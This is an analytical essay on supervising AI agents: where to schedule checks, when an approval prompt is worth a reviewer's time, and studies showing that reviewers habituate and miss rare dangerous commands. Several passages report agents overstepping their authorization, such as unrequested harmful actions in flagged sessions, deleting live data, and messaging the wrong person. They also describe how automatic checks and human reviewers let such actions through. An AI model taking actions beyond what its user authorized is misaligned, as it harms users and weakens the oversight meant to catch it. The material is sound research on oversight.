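An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task without an error. A manager who checks its work only at the end will therefore find something wrong in nearly two tasks out of three. Each time, she has to search back for the first mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids this, but at the decision times Hossain and colleagues measured, she would spend 5 to 13 minutes per task on approvals, even when nothing goes wrong.

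### How errors add up over a task

The 36% is 0.95 to the 20th power, which assumes that every step is equally reliable and that one mistake doesn't affect the next. On the same assumptions, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, so the chance for 40 steps is 13%. Small gains in reliability allow much longer tasks. Under the model in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 13 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

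Real agents' accuracy changes over a long task, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes, so a task with an error in it can still end well. Earlier mistakes can also make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a test on 304 software issues in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair began from correct code, but only 36.5% when it began from their own earlier changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what causes the failures.

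Compounding the per-step error rate predicts results more accurately on simple, uniform tasks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. They predicted from its error rate of 4.9% per step that it would get 45% of the chains right, and it got 51 out of 100 right.

### Where to place the checks

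Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's record from the beginning to find the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to correct that step and waited while it redid the rest.

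The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time for checks and repairs from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onward if the user chooses the best next check, and the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

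The first term is the time the user needs to judge whether the work is right after step *j*. The second term covers the case where it is right and the task continues from there. If it is wrong, the first error could be at any step since the last check, so the formula weights the time for each possibility by its probability. When the agent first went wrong at step *m*, the user inspects each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explains the mistake and waits while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. Only the steps before *m* are then known to be right, so the task resumes from *m* − 1.

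Each value depends on later ones, so the calculation runs backward from the end of the task. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps that succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time for corrections because it doesn't affect where the checks belong.

With four steps verified, the user can only check after step 5. This takes one unit, plus a 15% chance of spending two more on diagnosis and redoing and then facing the same check again, for an average of 1.5. With three steps verified, checking after step 4 would average 3.0 units and waiting until step 5 would average 2.4, so it is better to wait. With two steps verified, waiting until step 5 is again best, at 3.2 units. At the start of the task, the formula gives these averages, assuming the best choice of checks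 afterward:

| First check comes after | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7.7 |
| Step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 3 | 7.9 |
| Step 4 | 8.4 |
| Step 5 | 8.9 |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, only step 1 is verified, and the next check should come after step 3.

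The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps have a 51% chance of containing an error, compared with 35% for the last three. Where errors are likely, the agent will probably have to redo whatever it does before the next check. In a 16-step simulation with four weak steps in the middle, the best schedule concentrated its checks around those four. Checks should be further apart when confirming takes longer, or when mistaken steps are quick to find and redo. They should also become less frequent as agents improve. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent was at most 70% reliable, but only one, at the end, when it was 99% reliable.

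Zhao and colleagues derive a shorter rule for evenly spaced checks. If a failed check sends the agent back to the previous one, then for cheap checks and rare errors

best number of steps between checks ≈ √(cost of a check / error rate per step)

where the cost of a check is measured in steps of the agent's work. Suppose a check takes 38.6 seconds and the agent takes ten seconds per step. The exact version of the rule gives a check every seven steps at a 5% error rate, every 18 at 1% and every 60 at 0.1%. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the cheapest of the intervals they tried matched their prediction at each of three prices for a check, although a flawless program did the checking instead of a person.

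The rule also assumes that a check takes the same time however many steps it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the best interval drops to a single step. Checking less often saves time only when one look can cover many steps, as when a full shopping cart shows whether the agent added the right items. A reviewer who has to read thirty deletions one by one gains much less from seeing them together.

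### The test against checking at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the researchers assumed that the agent got 87.5%, 91% and 93% of the steps right, respectively, so it had about a one-in-three chance of finishing any task without an error. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks along the way and once with a single check at the end.

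The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred to check at the end, and two had no preference.

The study compared a few checks with checking at the end, so it is not evidence that people finish sooner with a few checks than with step approval. Only simulations address that. The researchers simulated randomly placed checks 5,000 times at each of a range of frequencies, and both very few and very many checks took longer than a moderate number. Their own schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks, and only a little from their exact placement.

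The 13.54% average saving also depends on when errors occur. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Both runs in each pair contained an error in the same place. If an agent succeeds a third of the time, the extra checks only add time to those successful runs, so the average saving in use would probably be smaller.

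Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Asking before the work starts therefore changes what the agent does far more often than asking about a single action, which is consistent with the gain from early checks. Users may reject many of those plans simply because they want a different approach.

### Assumptions that real tasks break

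The agent's own work took up 78% of the time in the study. In the model, a minute of waiting for the agent counts the same as a minute of checking. That is reasonable for someone who sits and watches. Someone who does other work in the meantime loses little when the agent redoes ten steps, and may lose more when it interrupts her to ask for a check.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that every result is clearly right or wrong and that the user can tell which. In their preliminary study with real agents, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings in which the agent's choice was debatable, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to recover by itself.

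The model doesn't account for the chance that a user misses an error during a check, and once she confirms a step, it treats all earlier steps as correct. If she misses an error at one check, she therefore won't search the steps that contain it at the next. Suppose she checks a 20-step task only at the end and notices 60% of faulty results. Even if every repair succeeds, 26% of her tasks will finish with an error she doesn't know about.

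Setting the schedule also requires an estimate of how reliable each step is. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with results from standard tests and updating them as the user finds errors, but they warn that agents often do better on such tests than in practice. Users may overestimate reliability too. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it.

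Finally, the model measures every error by the time needed to repair it, which is why the checks disappear as agents become reliable. A 16-step task at 99% reliability still has a 15% chance of containing an error, and a check at the end is enough only if the agent can redo whatever went wrong. If step 9 sends the contracts to the wrong client, a reviewer following the schedule that saves the most time will find the mistake too late.

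### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Computer scientists had worked on the value of a single question long before agents could send contracts. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting scheduled and then chose between scheduling it, asking first and doing nothing. Each choice had one value if the user wanted the meeting and another if not. The table shows how this works with invented values:

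| | User wants the meeting | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants the meeting is *p*, scheduling it is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8*p*. The program should do nothing when *p* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. These limits depend on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating on something else and asking is worth only 0.6, the program should ask only when *p* is between 50% and 60%.

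How sure the program must be before acting without asking also depends on the harm an unwanted action would do. If one scored −20 instead of 0, perhaps because it destroyed a file, the program would have to be 99% sure. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show that approval prompts are unnecessary, since users may have good reason to want a say over the other 3%.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. People took longer to accept help when a message was long, because they wanted to read it first, so LookOut waited before offering help.

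### When one approval is worth the time

For an approval prompt, a similar calculation needs only four quantities. Let *b* be the probability that the proposal is bad, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *t* the cost of her time. Without review, the expected loss is *bL*. With review, it is *b*(1 − *c*)*L*, because some bad proposals still get through, plus the cost *t*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

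*b* × *c* × *L* > *t*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for checking data that software has extracted from documents. The version that assumes a perfect reviewer is much older, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites work on it from 1977.

Suppose a proposal has a 1% chance of being bad, and a bad one would waste two hours (7,200 seconds) of work. A perfect reviewer would save an average of 72 seconds per proposal, so her review is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad proposals, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, would save only 9.8 seconds. To justify spending 16.3 seconds on a review, the median for a conventional prompt, a reviewer would have to catch at least 23% of bad proposals, and to justify 38.6 seconds, at least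 54%.

The reviewer can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts in which checking every line took 27 minutes and each missed error meant ten hours lost. A full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. But a single three-minute lookup found 32% of the errors, so it saves time if more than about 1.6% of drafts contain one. People may not find errors as quickly as the AI did. Still, the result suggests that a short look at the riskiest part of a proposal can be worthwhile when a full review isn't.

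Some requests fail the rule however skilled the reviewer is. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that users of the agent OpenClaw objected more to requests about steps they had already approved than to approval requests in general. If the user's earlier answer still applies, asking again takes up her time and is very unlikely to prevent anything.

### False rejections and irreversible harm

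False rejections add to the cost of asking. If the reviewer's false rejection rate is *f* and each mistake costs *F*, the condition becomes

*b* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *F*

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) likewise counts the reviewer's false alarms as well as her misses. In the example above, suppose she rejects 3% of acceptable proposals and each false rejection takes five minutes to sort out. That adds an average of 8.9 seconds per request. The reviewer who catches 13.6% was saving 9.8 seconds, so she would have to decide in less than a second for her review to save time. If the agent quickly finds another way to do the job, *F* is much smaller and false rejections hardly matter.

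*L* is usually small for an action that the agent can undo. If a spreadsheet goes into the wrong subfolder and moving it back takes a minute, a 1% chance of that mistake justifies at most 0.6 seconds of review. A later check can find it, along with any others. When the action is irreversible, a later check can't reduce the loss. If a deletion would destroy comments that took a colleague a full day to write, a 1% chance of that justifies at most 288 seconds of review by a perfect reviewer and 39 seconds by the weak one. Even the weak reviewer should then see the prompt, despite her small chance of catching the mistake, because nobody can prevent the loss later.

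Some designs ask for approval only before irreversible actions, because these can be a small share of what an agent does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and only those two actions were worth a prompt.

The rule is least reliable for the worst outcomes, because nobody has good estimates of how often they occur. If the true probability of a disaster is one in a thousand and the designer believes it is one in ten thousand, she will undervalue a review by a factor of ten. The rule also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a certain loss with the same average, and a company that could not survive the ruin has good reason to reject that. It also weighs one person's time against another person's loss, since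 the manager spends her time protecting her colleague's comments. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. That is sensible wherever a designer can recognize such an action but can't reliably estimate its risk.

### When one question affects the next

The rule applies to each proposal separately, so for a run of identical actions it means reviewing all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how this changes when unreviewed mistakes spread to later actions. In one of its examples, the expected harm from a single action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so under the rule no action would be reviewed. When the harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions, the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions. The exact share depends on how fast mistakes spread,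 which would have to be measured for each kind of work.

Answering one question also delays the reviewer's other requests, so *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as a drawback of review. The busier the reviewer is, the riskier a proposal must be to justify asking her. Horvitz and Paek (2007) applied the same idea to an automated telephone system, which took into account how busy the receptionists were before transferring a caller to one.

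Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents that need information from the same person. Each agent can search its records for the answer, ask her, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because she can answer while it keeps working, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Which question she should answer next depends on everything else that is waiting, so no score calculated for each agent separately gives the best order. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. They assumed that the person always answers correctly, and their agents asked for missing information, not for permission. An agent that needs permission to delete a file can similarly ask early and sort other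 files while it waits, as long as that work doesn't depend on the deletion.

All these calculations also treat the catch rate as fixed. If frequent requests make a reviewer less careful, each request makes later ones less useful, and the rule ignores this effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests increase. Harmful actions went through unseen when she received too few requests, but too many led her to approve harmful actions herself, so asking about everything was less safe than asking about a selection. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and the simulation used no data from real people.

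## Whether reviewers keep paying attention

Only an experiment with real people can show how careless repeated requests make a reviewer, because a simulation can only assume the effect. The largest such experiment so far is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a week before it began replacing manual approval in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no damage.

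Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error is about two percentage points on each figure. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
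|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, less than half their overall rate. Requiring both the check and the testers to approve every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have added so little apparently because the commands that got past the check also looked harmless to people.

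Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

Fatigue within a session also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, cared little about a test environment, or read the command without understanding what it would do.

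### How the study's design could bias the result

The test environment probably lowered the testers' catch rate. They had no files of their own to lose, and someone who assumes the environment is disposable may approve a command she knows is destructive. They also knew the code less well than its owner would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and they had no project of their own to finish. Having nothing to lose seems to outweigh these two effects only if testers recognized the danger and approved anyway. Anthropic could have asked them afterward whether they did.

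Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The average is sound, but it could mean that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven catches nearly all of them. An employer would want to know which, because in the second case it could choose better reviewers. One dangerous prompt per session is also probably more than most developers see in ordinary work. If people miss rare dangers more often, the catch rate in real use could be lower than 13.6%. It could also be higher, because a developer who has lost a database learns from the mistake, and testers who saw only one dangerous prompt had no chance to do so.

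The commands were also unusually blatant. In its March report, Anthropic described real overreach as reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorized, which should be harder to recognize. The check missed 17% of real overreaching actions in the March test and 11% of the commands in this study. Both the testers and the check may therefore do worse in practice.

Anthropic built the check and had a commercial reason to want this result. It knew what the check was designed to block, so it could easily have chosen commands of that kind, even without meaning to. That would inflate the 89% but would not lower the 13.6%. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the check rejected harmless commands in the study. A stricter reviewer rejects more commands, both harmful and harmless, but the check blocked only 0.4% of acceptable actions in March, so strictness alone is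 unlikely to explain the difference.

People did much better in the independent experiment mentioned earlier, which simulated a day of agent actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants rejected 59.6% of these overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the actions the job required, spending an average of only eight seconds on each prompt. The rejection rate rises to 68% if we exclude one fairly innocent overreaching action, a phone call to the airport that 88% approved.

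Yan's experiment differed from Anthropic's in almost everything that might affect attention. Bad proposals made up 39% of the total, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session ended after 18 prompts. Still, the experiment shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

A proper replication would follow developers in their own projects, using software that displays dangerous commands but never runs them. Outside researchers would choose the commands, including some that look like a natural part of the task. They would also randomize when each command appears, so that some developers see it at the fifth prompt and others at the two-hundredth. Each developer should see several dangerous commands over a few weeks, and the researchers should also record how often each developer rejects harmless ones. A second group could see only the commands that an automatic check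 flags as doubtful, to test whether people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but Claude's models had also changed, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Anthropic interprets the contrast between this 3% and the 39% of plans that users reject as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because plans are longer and less frequent than permission prompts, and they arrive before the user has turned to something else. The 39% rejection rate also shows that users are not approving every plan by reflex.

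But the same contrast could arise without any difference in attention. A plan contains many choices, and a user may object to any of them. If she objects to 3% of single choices and a plan contains 16 independent ones, she will object to something in 39% of plans. She may also want a different approach, whereas few people care how an agent lists a folder. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in prompts and count how many of each reviewers catch. The one experiment on plans described earlier is discouraging, since participants who could not edit the plans were about as likely to distrust the sound ones as the flawed ones.

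*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives better evidence that the same person can be careful with one kind of review and careless with another. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy use may explain part of it. The developers were describing their own habits, and the survey didn't record whether the actions they approved this way were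 harmful.

High approval rates cause a further problem if a product treats them as evidence of what the user prefers. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone may repeatedly approve the same kind of request because she is tired or in a hurry. If an agent learned from those approvals to stop asking, it would be treating her inattention as permission.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

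Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover actions with a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose the same number of sessions in each mode, 63, contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for example, the systems tended to flag sessions in which the check had blocked something. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they made up.

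Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow this advice will use manual approval where a mistake does the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But sessions in auto mode can run longer without a break. This gives the agent more opportunities to do harm and would make auto mode look worse than it is.

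A less obvious weakness is that the check and the grader are both models answering nearly the same question, whether the user authorized a dangerous action. If both mistake a vague request such as "clean up" for consent, the check will let the action through and the grader will not count it as unrequested harm. Such errors would lower the figure for auto mode in particular, because the check is more likely to have blocked the harmful actions that the grader would have counted. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session had used would help settle this. The comparison is still useful because it concerns real damage instead of an invented command, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

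### Getting used to warnings

Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a declining response to something repeated. People begin to habituate to computer warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. They found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and declined further after that.

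Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this work to longer periods. In one experiment, they combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day workweek. Participants paid less attention to the warnings as the week went on, and their attention only partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded these warnings substantially less.

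Partial recovery could explain why Anthropic's testers did poorly even early in a session. Someone who approved hundreds of prompts last week still has much of the habit on Monday.

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment that resembles Anthropic's. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

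Security warnings are most comparable to approval prompts when the prompts share a layout and the right answer is nearly always yes. The comparison is weaker because each approval prompt contains a different command, so a reviewer who reads it sees something new, while a browser shows the same warning each time. Security warnings also indicate that something may be wrong, which most approval prompts don't. A user who has stopped responding to danger signs may behave differently from one who never saw any.

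### Missing what is rare

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the effect as very robust and notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

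The best evidence from working experts comes from breast cancer screening at a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular caseload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of them had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the single session.

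Part of the effect may come from motor habit, since a person who has pressed "nothing there" dozens of times can press it again before she has finished looking. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff let participants take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. However, in 2009 Van Wert and colleagues used more complex, baggage-like images and still found many misses, even though participants could correct their answers. If approval clicks include such slips, a delay of a few seconds between the click and the action would let reviewers undo some of them.

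Boredom also contributes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in half for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search. Accuracy was lower when people's minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for more than half of the rarity effect in most of the analyses.

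Some bias toward approval is also reasonable. Suppose a command looks suspicious ten times as often when it is harmful as when it is harmless. If half of all proposed commands were harmful, a suspicious-looking one would be harmful 91% of the time. If only one in a thousand is harmful, the figure is about 1%. A reviewer who has learned from experience that most suspicious-looking commands are harmless will approve most of them and nearly always be right. But she will also approve a command that destroys the database, unless she takes into account that approving a harmful command is much worse than rejecting a harmless one.

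An approval prompt, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until someone deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts mammograms with older vigilance experiments, in which the signal appeared only briefly. But a reviewer mostly has to understand a command to judge it, whereas finding a T only requires seeing it. The comparison therefore fits best for long scripts and logs, where a reviewer has to find one dangerous line among many harmless ones.

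### Reliable automation and clinical alerts

People also check a system less when it has worked well for a long time, a tendency researchers call complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did not become complacent.

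Someone who writes code or answers email while an agent works is in a similar position to the participants with several tasks. The main difference is that the aircraft system failed silently, while an agent that needs approval stops and prompts the user. *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge's essay on industrial operators, raises the same difficulty, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes applying the essay to software agents as "analogical rather than measured".

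Interviews and an experiment with current AI tools support part of the analogy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they stayed busy prompting and approving without thinking about the content. In the experiment that followed, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed defects that made a visible test fail. When the code passed its tests but was still wrong, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. However, they were checking finished code, and the experiment doesn't show that an earlier run of successes caused the misses.

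Records of real code reviews cover a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* compared the earlier and later halves of 11,429 reviews by 400 people and found that approvals of agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of code by human authors in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Without knowing which approved changes were faulty, nobody can tell whether reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more or had become complacent.

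Hospitals have similar trouble with software that warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30%. It also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time, and a heavier patient load made no difference. The results suggest that clinicians ignored reminders more because they got too many uninformative ones at once than because they gradually became less sensitive to them.

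That is another reason not to ask again about things the user has already settled. The comparison is limited because a clinician may have good medical reasons for dismissing an alert, and the fall in acceptance doesn't show how many important alerts she missed. The tasks also differ, since a clinical alert warns a doctor against her own decision, whereas an agent's user is asked to approve a decision the agent has made.

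### Showing fewer prompts

All of these mechanisms suggest that reviewers would do better with fewer prompts, and designers know how to reduce them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If one of 1,000 prompts was bad and the sandbox left 160 prompts including that one, the share of bad prompts would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Bad prompts would still be far rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, so the reviewer would have less to read but would still rarely see a bad one.

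There is little direct evidence that fewer prompts raise the catch rate. If Anthropic's testers had always been as alert as they were early in a session, they would have rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. They rejected 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% among people who saw all 18. The group that wrote its own rules did worst, stopping only about 40% of the overreach, though it saw an average of just 10.9 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit over a full day. But it suggests that filtering can let more overreach through, perhaps because people relax when they believe a model or a rule is already protecting them.

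### Varying the prompts

Another approach is to keep changing how a prompt looks. Vance and colleagues tested warnings that changed color, added a symbol, or jiggled or grew as they appeared. Attention declined much less than with fixed warnings, and in their three-week field experiment people kept heeding the varied ones at a high rate. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from the BYU Marriott School of Business at their university, put the improvement at 20 percent.

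Some developers answer an agent's prompts far more often than people install apps, so at a hundred prompts a day this effect might wear off within days. Changing the appearance also draws as much attention to harmless prompts as to risky ones. A designer could instead reserve a different appearance for risky actions, but an automatic system would have to identify them, and users may learn to ignore ordinary-looking prompts. Nobody appears to have tested either version on approval prompts for agents.

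Slowing people down is a less promising idea. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to reduce the rarity effect. Researchers made participants wait before answering, showed them half of each image at a time, and used eye tracking to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Recording participants on video improved their searching overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

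### Planting test prompts

Planted test prompts, like the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues propose, are the most direct way to measure the catch rate. Airports routinely test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

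*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for people who oversee agents. A company could also give people plenty of time to recheck past decisions and compare the results with what reviewers decided under their normal workload.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with 30 planted prompts takes only about eight minutes of her time, at 16.3 seconds per prompt. If she caught 18 of them, her catch rate would be between about 42% and 75%, which is precise enough to distinguish her from the testers in Anthropic's study. If one prompt in every 50 were planted, she would have to answer 1,500 prompts to see 30 planted ones, so a company would learn how attentive a team is much sooner than how attentive any one reviewer is.

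Planted targets can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues had students search displays for letters, mixed in extra displays containing a known target, and told the students afterward where that target was. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare targets but also led to more false alarms.

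People improved only at finding the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Planted deletions might therefore teach a reviewer to look for deletions but still approve data leaks. A company would have to plant every kind of harm it worries about, including harmful actions that look like sensible work.

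Students also seemed to benefit because the planted targets made them expect more targets, not because of the feedback. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one real proposal in a thousand is bad, raising the share of bad proposals to about 5% would mean planting one in every 20 prompts. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would then see five planted bad proposals, which is a lot for a person who already has too many prompts. A much lower rate is enough to measure attention but might do little to improve it.

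Test prompts also need an answer that nobody would dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, so a company that planted borderline cases would partly be measuring differences of opinion. Even with a clear case, the company can't tell from a wrong answer whether the reviewer ignored the prompt or read it and didn't understand what the command would do.

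## Whether reviewers understand what a step will do

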